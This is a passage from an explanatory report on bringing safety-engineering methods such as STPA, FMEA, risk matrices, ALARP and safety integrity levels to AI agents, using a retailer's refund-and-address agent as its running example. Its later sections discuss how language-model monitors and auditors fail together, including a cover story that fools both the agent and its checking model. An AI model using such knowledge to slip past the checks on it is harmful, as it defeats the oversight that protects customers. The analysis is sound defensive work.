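- **H1:** someone other than the account holder can learn her home address (L1).
- **H2:** a refund is on its way to someone who isn't entitled to it (L2).

The analyst turns each hazard into a safety constraint by reversing it. Reversing H2, for example, gives the retailer the rule that a refund must go only to the person entitled to it.

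The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions, and what information comes back. It can also be written as a table:

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of customer service | The agent | Sets the refund limit; suspends the agent | Monthly totals and complaints |
| Agent | Customer accounts | Reads and changes addresses | The current account details |
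| Agent | Refund system | Orders a refund | "Paid" or "refused" |
| Refund system | Payments | Credits a card or posts a gift card | For cards, confirmation from the bank; for gift cards, none |

The last column already shows a problem. The refund system reports "paid" when it mails a gift card, but neither the agent nor the head of customer service gets any record of who opened the envelope.

For each control action, the analyst considers the four ways in which it can be unsafe, which Thomas (2013) sets out. For refunds, they might be:

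| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary action is not given | The agent doesn't refund a customer who returned her order |
| An unsafe action is given | The agent orders a refund that will go to someone else |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent orders a refund after an address change, before the customer has confirmed where to send it |
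| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The head of customer service suspends refunds during a fraud, but resumes them before anyone has fixed the cause |

The final step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose a customer asks the agent to deliver a birthday present to her brother, and verifies her identity by entering the code from her phone. The agent's only tool for redirecting a parcel changes the address on the account. The agent uses that tool, and the present arrives.

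A week later she returns a $150 coat. The agent confirms the return and orders the refund, which is below its $200 limit. The refund system is designed to credit the original card or, if it has expired, post a gift card to the address on the account. Her card has expired, so the gift card goes to her brother, who assumes it is part of his present.

Each step met its specification. The identity check recognised the right person, the agent did what she asked, and the refund system followed its rule. The problem arises because the address means "where to send this parcel" in one step and "where the customer lives" in another. The retailer could give the agent a separate tool for one-off deliveries, or require the customer to confirm the destination whenever a refund can't go back to the original card. An impostor who got past the code could exploit the same weakness.

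The register entry would have missed this case because it covers only impostors; there was none here, and the entry's control had worked. An entry for "refund errors" might not have helped either, since the system sent the right amount to the address it was given. An analyst using FMEA could catch the problem, but only if they thought to count posting a gift card to the recorded address as a failure, even though the refund system is meant to do that.

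STPA can also identify dangers that a new control creates. For example, the retailer might send a letter to the old address after every change, so that customers notice if a thief has redirected their parcels. But if the letter mentions the new address, and the customer has left a violent partner who still lives at the old one, the retailer has told the partner where to find her. STPA treats the letter as a control action, so the analyst has to ask when sending it would be unsafe. The register would probably list the letter only as an extra control against fraud.

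A good workshop could have found both problems. The retailer could also make its register much better by copying the results of an STPA into it.

### Trials on AI systems

An invented case can't show how well these methods work on real AI. Researchers have tried them on several systems, but mostly to see whether the methods can be used at all.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022) interviewed 30 practitioners who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies, and asked for their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. They concluded that the methods could give this work a suitable structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. First reactions are weak evidence of how many hazards the practitioners would have found with these methods.

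The following year, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to an image generator. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models, then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its filters, and using the product. For the training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. Both analyses showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, or words used by particular social groups, a problem the researchers hadn't seen discussed elsewhere.

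STPA also found problems between teams, such as that the team setting the requirements for filtering might deliver them too late for the product team to use. This fits the claim that STPA directs attention to interactions, but the study is weak evidence on which method finds more. One researcher led both analyses using the same interviews, so ideas could easily carry over from one to the other, and the researchers didn't try to make either list complete.

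In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems: a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin pump, and image generators used for storyboards. They found that the steps carried over with some changes. They had to allow for differences in an AI system's place in the control structure. The sepsis model only advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to act on its warnings, the model effectively controls what they do. The researchers also had to allow for retraining, updates and wider use, which can change a system faster than its safeguards change. Even if an audit of the sepsis model alone showed acceptable accuracy, a doctor could still make the wrong diagnosis by misreading or overtrusting a warning.

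Mylius tried STPA on a published scenario in which an AI company's internal research agent might leak confidential code, and concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. The scenario was not a real deployment, and Mylius recommends trials with information from a system's developers.

The study by Doshi and colleagues is closest to the retailer's case. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, and approves moving the meeting. The agent moves it and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The agent is supposed to read the calendar, move meetings and notify the people invited.

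Doshi and colleagues used STPA to derive requirements, such as keeping private details out of notification emails, and turned them into precise rules about which data may reach which tool. They then built a mathematical model of the agent and had software check every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings. They had not yet built the component that would enforce the rules on a working agent, and the rules only help if someone has correctly labelled the data as private. Unlike most entries in a risk register, "no private data in emails to people outside the appointment" is something a program can check.

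### What the analysts miss

None of these trials compared the list of hazards with what later went wrong. Hospitals have made this comparison for FMEA, and the results were discouraging.

Two teams in different hospitals of the same English health trust each analysed how staff give two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They described the process in much the same five steps, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 were on both lists. Together the teams found 83 different failures, so a hospital relying only on its own team would have missed at least 33. Real differences between the hospitals may explain some of the mismatch, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

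In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) then compared the teams' work with three years of the trust's incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* likewise found that the local FMEA at a UK radiotherapy centre had missed 13 of 38 incidents.

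Incident reports are themselves incomplete, so these fractions are rough. By these fractions, the analyses anticipated more than half of the incidents, which is useful, but a company shouldn't treat a finished FMEA as a complete list. It should check the table against complaints and incident records. The results from the two hospital teams are a good reason to have a second group do the analysis separately. Rismani and colleagues suggest the same for STPA, because its results also depend on the analysts' views and assumptions.

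Neither Mylius nor Rismani and colleagues tested their STPA results against later incidents, so their work can't show whether STPA misses less. It might have done better on the omitted doses, because its users look first for actions that nobody takes. HAZOP's guide word "no" would prompt the same question.

### The cost of looking

*A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) advises hospitals to allow 10 to 15 hours of meetings for a first FMEA on a narrow topic. For a team of six, that is 60 to 90 hours of staff time. The lead researcher on the image generator spent 10 to 12 hours on each method for each of the three stages, not counting the interviews and workshops.

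STPA takes longer on a large system. Mylius cites a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and catching these at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, but if it is even half right, the effort was small compared with the harm it could have prevented. Most companies would still have to reserve STPA for top-tier systems.

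Language models may lower the cost of STPA. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, tested them on STPA models built by engineers and researchers, and reported that the language models completed parts of the analysis with high accuracy. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents cost, not value, as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA. It also applies STPA to a software tool that performs the analysis, and identifies hazards such as a report emailed while errors are still unresolved, or a tampered system description that steers the results. An engineer who accepts the tool's list without thinking about the system also loses much of the benefit of the analysis.

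Another limitation for managers is that STPA doesn't produce probabilities. The retailer would learn that a gift card can go to the wrong house, but not whether this happens twice a year or twice a day. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best available for frontier AI, where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. That argument is less convincing for a retailer with 200,000 conversations a month, which could count how many refunds follow an address change.

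### General-purpose models and particular uses

A more basic objection to hazard analysis for AI is that nobody can list everything people will ask of a language model, so even months of analysis can miss the uses that matter. An engineer can list what a valve is for, but a language model can write poems, give medical advice and operate software. Ziosi and colleagues observe that general-purpose systems strain methods that engineers developed for bounded, deterministic ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agents combine the unpredictability of language models with the compounding effects of decisions they make on their own.

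A deployer can analyse a specific use of the model rather than everything it could do. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague to analyse for image generators, so they looked at how someone makes and publishes a particular storyboard, where people can control the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. Doshi and colleagues similarly focus on agents with a specific task, and concede that general-purpose agents are difficult to secure because their safety requirements are hard to state precisely.

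The reply works well for the retailer's refunds. Whatever its model is capable of, the agent can only read accounts, change addresses and issue refunds, and an analyst can examine each action. The reply works less well for what the agent says. A customer may ask whether a skin cream is safe to use with her medication, and the agent may give a confident wrong answer without using any tool. The retailer can restrict the topics and test a sample of conversations, but it can't list every possible conversation.

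The objection is much stronger for an office assistant that has access to email and shared files and that every employee can use for anything. The company hasn't chosen a particular use, so the analyst has little basis for limiting the scope of the analysis. The company could start by splitting the assistant into several with narrower access, such as one that can read contracts but can't send email. Even then, the analysis covers only the tools an agent had at the time. If the retailer later lets its agent open credit accounts, someone has to add that action to the control structure and work through the four kinds of unsafe control action again.

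## Estimating risk and deciding what is acceptable

After a thorough hazard analysis, the retailer might have a list of 40 ways its agent could harm someone, too many to fix at once. Managers have to judge how likely and how severe each one is, then decide which they can tolerate. Most companies do this on a coloured grid, against a limit they set themselves. Safety engineers more often have to show that they meet a limit set by a regulator or a standard.

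### Risk matrices

A risk matrix plots likelihood, in bands such as "unlikely", against severity, in bands such as "major". Each cell has a colour or a score, and the score is often the product of the numbers assigned to its two bands. Companies use matrices to rank risks, justify proposals and show that a control has worked, as Pickering describes in *Risk matrices*.

Suppose the retailer uses five bands each for likelihood and severity. Parcel theft happens 20 times a month and costs $100 each time, so it gets 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity. Disclosing an address to a violent former partner gets 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity. Multiplying the bands gives both risks a score of 5, so a stolen parcel ranks level with a possible killing. The multiplication has no real meaning because the band numbers only put outcomes in order, and a severity of 5 does not mean that a death is five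 times as bad as a lost parcel. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects faults of this kind and argues for replacing scores with real quantities, with ranges and probability distributions.

A matrix can also rank risks wrongly even when it is filled in correctly. Suppose the likelihood bands split at 10% and the severity bands at $100,000. A 9% chance of losing $900,000 has an expected loss of $81,000, and an 11% chance of losing $110,000 has an expected loss of $12,100. Both losses fall in the upper severity band, but only the 11% chance falls in the upper likelihood band, so the matrix ranks the second risk higher, although its expected loss is about 15% of the first's. Adding more bands would separate this pair but misrank other pairs near the new boundaries. Matrices perform worst when frequent events are mild and rare ones are severe, which is roughly the retailer's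 situation.

In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, even though national and international standards had encouraged their use. Talbot (2018), a practitioner, repeats Cox's point that a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs of hazards, but still defends matrices because they bring some consistency, keep a workshop on track and produce a result quickly. These are real advantages, but they mostly help the people running the workshop. The retailer could keep the grid for display and write the estimate beside each entry, such as "20 a month, $100 each", which takes a minute and lets someone check it later.

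The materiality rating in the Federal Reserve's guidance also resembles a matrix, with exposure and purpose as its two factors. Neither factor measures how often the model is wrong, so a very accurate model and a very inaccurate one could have the same rating.

### Adding up the scores for the board

A board won't read 40 rows of a risk register about one agent. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), draft guidance for NIST, recommends feeding the registers for individual systems into an enterprise risk profile, which shows senior leaders the technology risks alongside the organisation's other risks. NIST has a companion guide on combining cybersecurity risk data from across an organisation, and another in the same series on estimating the risks. *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk*, a comment from the FAIR Institute, which promotes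 quantifying cyber risk, praises the draft of the estimation guide for including past data and three-point estimates (a lowest, a most likely and a highest value).

Numbers matter here because nobody can add colours. Suppose the retailer runs 30 AI tools, and each has a 1% chance per year of exposing customer records on a large scale. Each register shows this risk in the lowest likelihood band, and a summary that averages the ratings will show it there too. But if the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

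1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

If many of the tools use the same provider's model, they will tend to fail at the same time. Fewer years will then include a failure, but those years will be much worse.

Harm to customers can also be lost when risks are reported to the board. Witte's draft places technology risks in the context of the organisation's mission and business objectives. The retailer's register lists the customer as a victim of parcel theft, but the board may see only a figure for fraud losses. The retailer can avoid this by reporting harm to customers on a separate line.

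### Who sets the limit

NIST's AI framework leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept to achieve its aims.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, treat the tolerable level of risk as a matter for society, which regulators should settle through democratically legitimate processes. They use aviation as their model. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures, those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to less than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flight.

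In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan found much the same arrangement in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. Government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, and companies must show that they stay within it. The US nuclear regulator, for example, uses limits of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years and one large radioactive release per million. In AI, Behrens and Özcan found mostly self-governance and voluntary commitments. They also point out that the older industries often got their limits only after an accident had attracted attention. The United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams only in 1978, after several major dam failures, including Teton in 1976.

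AI systems vary much more than reactors do, but a regulator could still set a limit for a particular use, such as how many addresses customer-service systems may disclose to strangers per million conversations.

Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want AI developers to set and publish their own risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity over a given period. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can attach a probability to a scenario, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They write about companies that build the most advanced models, but a deployer can state its tolerance the same way. The retailer might accept up to five parcel thefts a month and one disclosure a year of a customer's address to someone who means them harm. Few managers would want to sign off on the second limit,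 which may be one reason companies don't state their limits.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The UK's nuclear regulator relies less on fixed numbers. Operators must reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until they can show that the cost of the next one would be disproportionate to the reduction in risk. British regulators usually combine this duty with an upper limit, above which they won't accept a risk, however much money that would save.

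ALARP could lead the retailer to a different decision than an ordinary tolerance would. Its agent still reads out a home address without first sending a code to the customer's phone. If 10,000 customers a month ask to hear the address on their account and each code costs 5 cents, sending the codes would cost $500 a month. Under an ordinary tolerance, the retailer has no further reason to pay this if it is within its limit for fraud losses. Under ALARP, it would have to send the codes unless it could show that $500 a month was out of proportion to the danger to its customers, which would be hard to argue.

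ALARP's weakness is that somebody has to judge what is disproportionate. Behrens and Özcan note that the UK regulator has to judge each facility individually, and that risk reduction can differ between facilities. A company that applies ALARP to itself, with no regulator to disagree, can easily decide that the next measure is too expensive.

Another rule, from French practice, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as what it replaces. The retailer could compare its agent with the call-centre staff who used to do the job, but it would need to know how often they gave addresses to impostors, and it probably doesn't.

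### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety engineers turn a tolerable accident rate into a target for one particular safeguard. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises too high about once in 10 years, and the tolerable rate for a rupture is once in 20,000 years. The shut-off system may then fail no more than once in 2,000 demands (10/20,000). IEC 61508 places that target in safety integrity level 3:

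| SIL | Chance of failure when needed | Failure-free trials needed to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The last column isn't part of the standard, and the next part of this section explains how to calculate it. The table applies to functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year. For functions used more often, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. The retailer's identity check runs all day, so an engineer would use the hourly limits for it.

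These ranges cover random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from mistakes in design or development. Engineers call these failures systematic because the same conditions will produce the same failure until someone changes the design. For systematic failures, IEC 61508 prescribes development and checking methods that become stricter at higher levels. It does not require a measured failure rate for each program.

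### What proof costs

Suppose testers pose as impostors n times, and the agent turns them away every time. If its true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the testers therefore need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At five minutes per attempt, this takes 250 hours. If the agent fails once, they need about 4,700 attempts in total to support the same claim.

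For severe harm, a rate of 1 in 1,000 is far too high. To show that the agent discloses an address to the wrong person in fewer than one conversation in a million, the retailer would need three million conversations without such a disclosure. That is 15 months of its traffic, and someone would have to check each conversation for a disclosure that nobody complained about. Proving the aviation limit this way would take three billion flight hours. Aircraft engineers instead build much of their case from the failure rates of parts and an analysis of how those parts combine. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) that this method doesn't work well for modern AI, because nobody can readily split a neural network into components with known failure rates.

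The 3/n rule also depends on conditions that AI tests often break. One is independence. A tester could write 30 cover stories and have a language model reword each of them 100 times, which produces 3,000 attempts in minutes. But an agent that refuses one version of a story will probably refuse the others too. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of versions of each story and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 attempts are worth about 59 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%, some 50 times worse than it looked.

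The result also applies only to the version the testers used. If the provider updates the model or the retailer rewrites the agent's instructions, neither can assume that the old result still holds. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. Engineers can repeat the tests after each change, but they need another 3,000 clean attempts each time.

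Finally, the test attempts have to resemble the real ones. A tester who makes up surnames poorly represents a former partner who knows the customer's birthday and may still have her old phone. Real attackers also look for the method that works, and once one of them posts a successful script online, the failure rate in last month's tests is no longer a good guide to the real one. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) recommends simulation to cover many chosen stress scenarios, and physical tests to check the simulation and find problems nobody had thought of. The retailer's equivalent of a physical test would be a limited trial with real customers, in which staff read every conversation.

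### Whether to put numbers on AI risk

Some people conclude from these difficulties, with good arguments, that nobody can estimate AI failure rates well enough for numerical targets to be useful. Kroll and colleagues' complaint about managers who multiply unchecked probabilities is even more serious where there are hardly any failure data to check against. Ziosi and colleagues describe a field without a stable scientific consensus. Even Wisakanto and colleagues, who favour estimates, warn that an AI system may fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. Readers of a board paper also cannot tell an invented "0.01%" from a measured one. Even for ordinary software, safety engineers rely largely on development methods, so it may seem odd to demand a failure rate for a language model.

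Campos and colleagues reply that a developer without a stated tolerance still has one. Its choice of safeguards implies a level of risk, but outsiders can't see what that level is. They also warn that risk can keep rising as models become more capable, while the safeguards become less and less adequate. Their remedy is to link the tolerance to a measurable sign of risk and a measurable target for the safeguard. For the retailer's parcel thefts, the link is simple:

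thefts = attempts × (1 − share of attempts stopped).

With 20 attempts a month and a tolerance of five thefts, the identity check has to stop 75% of them. If attempts rise to 40, it has to stop 87.5%. The retailer can work this out in advance and decide that the agent will stop changing addresses if the check can't reach the new target. Campos and colleagues propose a similar rule for developers, who would pause development until their safeguards were good enough.

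Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use, estimates the probability and severity of each path to an accident. The AI version by Wisakanto and colleagues breaks a scenario into steps and has assessors record their evidence and assumptions. Because data are scarce, assessors choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. These bands have part of the same problem as risk matrices. If each probability and severity band spans a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss. But someone can later check an estimate such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000" by counting failures, which isn't possible with a word like "unlikely".

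Much of the disagreement over risk estimates goes away once people specify what the estimate is for. Suppose the retailer's best guess is that between one conversation in 10 million and one in 100,000 discloses a customer's address to a violent pursuer. At 2.4 million conversations a year, that means between 0.24 and 24 disclosures, which is a very imprecise estimate. If sending a code before reading out an address costs $6,000 a year and prevents them all, the retailer pays between $250 and $25,000 for each disclosure it prevents. Even $25,000 is worth paying given what may happen to the customer, so the estimate is good enough for deciding whether to send codes. But the retailer can't use the same estimate to show that it stays within a limit of one disclosure a year.

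Campos and colleagues concede that current quantitative methods can't rigorously demonstrate that safeguards keep risk below the tolerance, so the sceptics are right about proof, at least for rare and severe harm. But a rough estimate with its assumptions written down is better than a colour rating for choosing between measures, and the retailer can correct its estimates of common problems, such as parcel theft, every month.

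### AI in safety functions

Engineers who build safety functions have mostly been wary of AI. In 2022, KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* found no usable information in IEC 61508 on dealing with AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI. The report describes methods and risk factors but sets no requirements. It includes the two professions' differing definitions of risk, then uses the one based on harm.

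TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how much influence the AI has on the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | It is in the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | It is in the safety-related system but can't make such decisions; it may run diagnostics, for example |
| B1 | Engineers use it only to develop the system, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
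| B2 | Engineers use it only to develop the system, and the resulting function can't make such decisions |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function is needed |
| D | It is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify other methods that give the AI the properties it needs. In Class III, engineers can't identify such methods.

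TR 5469 covers electronic systems that protect people, property and the environment, so it applies to the retailer only by analogy, though a useful one. If the language model judges whether a caller sounds genuine, it is at level A1, and the retailer has to rely on test results with all the weaknesses described above. If instead the account system blocks any change or disclosure of an address until the caller enters the right code, the model affects how often the check runs but can't bypass it, which is close to level C. The retailer then relies on a few lines of ordinary code that compare six digits, which it can test far more thoroughly than the model. Egawa and Mariani describe this kind of supervision as one of several ways to build a safe system around AI, along with non-AI back-ups and redundant models. The check can still fail, for instance if the pursuer has the customer's phone.

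TR 5469 also warns about systems that keep learning after release, because their behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Learning from common cases can make a system worse at handling rare but critical ones.

The successor to TR 5469 is a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements and was still in development in spring 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, a listing by the German standards body DIN, showed Part 1 as a project in May. Part 1 is meant to be used with existing functional safety standards. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* contains examples and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April.

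Medical device makers already have more specific guidance, which ISO (2026) published in June. It covers how to apply ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, to devices that use machine learning. Like the US bank guidance, it excludes generative AI, and it excludes large language models by name.

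## Designing safeguards

Some of the retailer's 40 listed hazards will exceed its limits, and others will be so cheap to reduce that it should act anyway. Enterprise frameworks usually offer four responses: avoid the risk by giving up the activity, reduce it with controls, transfer the cost to someone else (usually an insurer), or accept it. Safety standards concentrate on reducing the danger and rank the ways of doing so.

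### The ranking of safeguards

The US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, lists five kinds of safety measure from most to least effective. The table applies them to the $150 gift card that went to the customer's brother because the agent had changed the address on her account.

| Rank | Kind of measure | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the hazard by choosing a different design | The agent loses the power to change an account's address, so it can't redirect a later refund |
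| 2 | Change the design to make harm less likely or less severe | The agent can send gift cards of up to $20 only |
| 3 | Add an engineered safeguard | The refund system holds any gift card that follows an address change until the customer confirms the destination |
| 4 | Add a warning | An employee gets an alert when a refund follows an address change |
| 5 | Rely on procedures and training | Managers instruct staff to check the agent's work |

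Nearly all of these would appear in a risk register as "reduce". A manager could fill in the form correctly either by telling staff to check refunds or by taking the tool away from the agent. The EU AI Act is closer to the military standard here, since Article 9 puts design first, then other controls, then information and training.

The measures at the bottom rank low because they work only if somebody notices the problem and acts correctly every time. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when a hazard could kill or permanently disable someone. Disclosing an address to a violent former partner is such a hazard. An instruction to the agent, such as "never give an address to a suspicious caller", also belongs near the bottom, even though it looks like part of the software. The model will usually follow it, but nothing prevents the disclosure when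 it doesn't.

The ranking is a rule of thumb, and a redesign can move a danger instead of removing it. If the agent can't change addresses, both impostors and customers who have moved will ring the call centre instead. The retailer needs to compare the whole arrangement before and after the redesign. Lower-ranked measures are also quicker to introduce, because staff can start checking refunds the same day while engineers work on the refund system.

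Giving software less control also reduces the amount of checking that MIL-STD-882E requires. The standard assumes engineers can't estimate a software function's failure probability from historical data, so it bases the amount of checking on the severity of the possible harm and how much control the software has. If software could cause a death and nothing else could intervene, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. If it only gives an operator information they are free to ignore, engineers can skip the analysis of the design and code. This matters a lot for a language model, because nobody can review its billions of numerical parameters the way they would review code.

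### Fail-safe design and limiters

A fail-safe system moves to a harmless state when part of it breaks. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. Similarly, a retailer can design its AI agent so that it can't change a customer's address when the service that sends verification codes is down. A careless design would let the change through to avoid annoying customers.

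Deciding which state is harmless takes some thought. Suppose a customer has just left a violent partner and wants to redirect a parcel. If the code service is down and the account keeps its old address, the parcel goes to the house where the partner still lives. A safer default is to hold the parcel at the warehouse until someone can verify the request.

Graceful degradation means losing functions in stages instead of all at once. If the language model becomes unreliable, the retailer could first switch off refunds and address changes, then let customers look up orders through an ordinary menu. Handing all 200,000 monthly conversations to human staff, at six minutes each, would take 20,000 hours a month, or about 125 full-time employees. A retailer that dismissed its call-centre staff when it bought the agent would not have enough people to do this.

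*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), raises the same concern about power, water and transport. It predicts that AI will gradually displace human labour, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. It recommends that operators build in resilience now, before changes become too costly or impractical. The retailer's case supports acting early, because keeping 20 experienced employees is much cheaper than recruiting 125 new ones during an outage.

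Engineers can also put a simple limiter around a complex component, like the code check in the retailer's account system. A limiter can be small enough to test exhaustively, or even to prove correct. The refund system could refuse any refund that exceeds $200 or the price paid, and any refund for an order it has already refunded. It could also stop all refunds once the day's total reaches $25,000, about twice the daily average. The daily cap limits the loss even from faults that nobody has thought of, although it may block honest customers in the week after Christmas.

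A limiter can enforce only rules that the retailer can state precisely. The brother's gift card was within all of these limits. A short program also cannot check whether the agent's advice about a skin cream is correct.

NIST has started to ask for these properties. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST concept note published in April, describes a planned version of the AI RMF for operators of critical infrastructure. The profile would address their need for deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, which language models usually don't, because they choose their words partly at random. An operator can more easily make the limiter deterministic, and one of the note's examples is a robot with a deterministic fail-safe controller.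 The note only outlines what the profile will cover and sets no failure rates, but it brings a voluntary enterprise framework noticeably closer to safety engineering.

### Checks that fail together

When one safeguard isn't enough, a second can help, but it helps less if the same fault can disable both. If two checks each miss 1% of bad cases and fail independently, about 1 in 10,000 bad cases will get past both. But the same dirt could block both shut-off valves on a tank, and checks on an AI system can also share causes of failure.

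Reliability engineers describe this with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. If each check fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. With p = 1% and β = 10%, the probability that both safeguards fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925. That is almost 11 times what it would be if the failures were independent, even though only a tenth of them have a shared cause.

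| Arrangement, with each check missing 1% | All checks miss the same case |
|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two checks, 10% of failures shared | 1 in 925 |
| Three checks, 10% of failures shared by all three | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two checks, 1% of failures shared | 1 in 5,050 |

Adding a third check of the same kind barely helps, while removing most of the causes of failure that the checks share makes the original pair more than five times better. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply this model to one AI system auditing another in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* and show that adding auditors cannot push the rate of missed faults below the rate at which the shared cause occurs.

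Correlated failures were a problem in software before language models existed. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists explained that some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so programmers working separately can make mistakes on the same ones.

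Suppose the retailer has a second language model read each conversation and approve or block the address change. If it is the same model as the agent, a cover story that works on one will probably work on the other. Using a different model reduces that risk, but both still read the same account record. If a thief has already replaced the phone number on the account, both see a correct code. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes the general point that using different models in a group of agents doesn't help when they all rely on the same faulty evidence. If three models vote, the step that combines their votes also becomes a single point of failure, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out.

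#### How often models make the same mistakes

Recent measurements put the share of failures with a common cause well above 10% for paired language models. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two language models checking agents' actions together missed 5.2% of the actions they should have blocked, compared with 1.1% if their errors had been independent. A set of fixed rules paired with a model missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. By the beta-factor formula, a shared cause would account for almost half of the two models' misses.

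Larger panels gain surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict less than one. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the survey statisticians' formula for effective sample size gives

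9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

A model from another family is still a better checker than a second copy of the same model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check product data for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on medical images and found that each was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced it, even though the researchers hid where the answers came from.

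Better models will make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The models tested are now old, so the exact figures may have changed. A deployer can measure the overlap on its own cases fairly easily by giving both models a few hundred examples with known answers and counting how often both fail.

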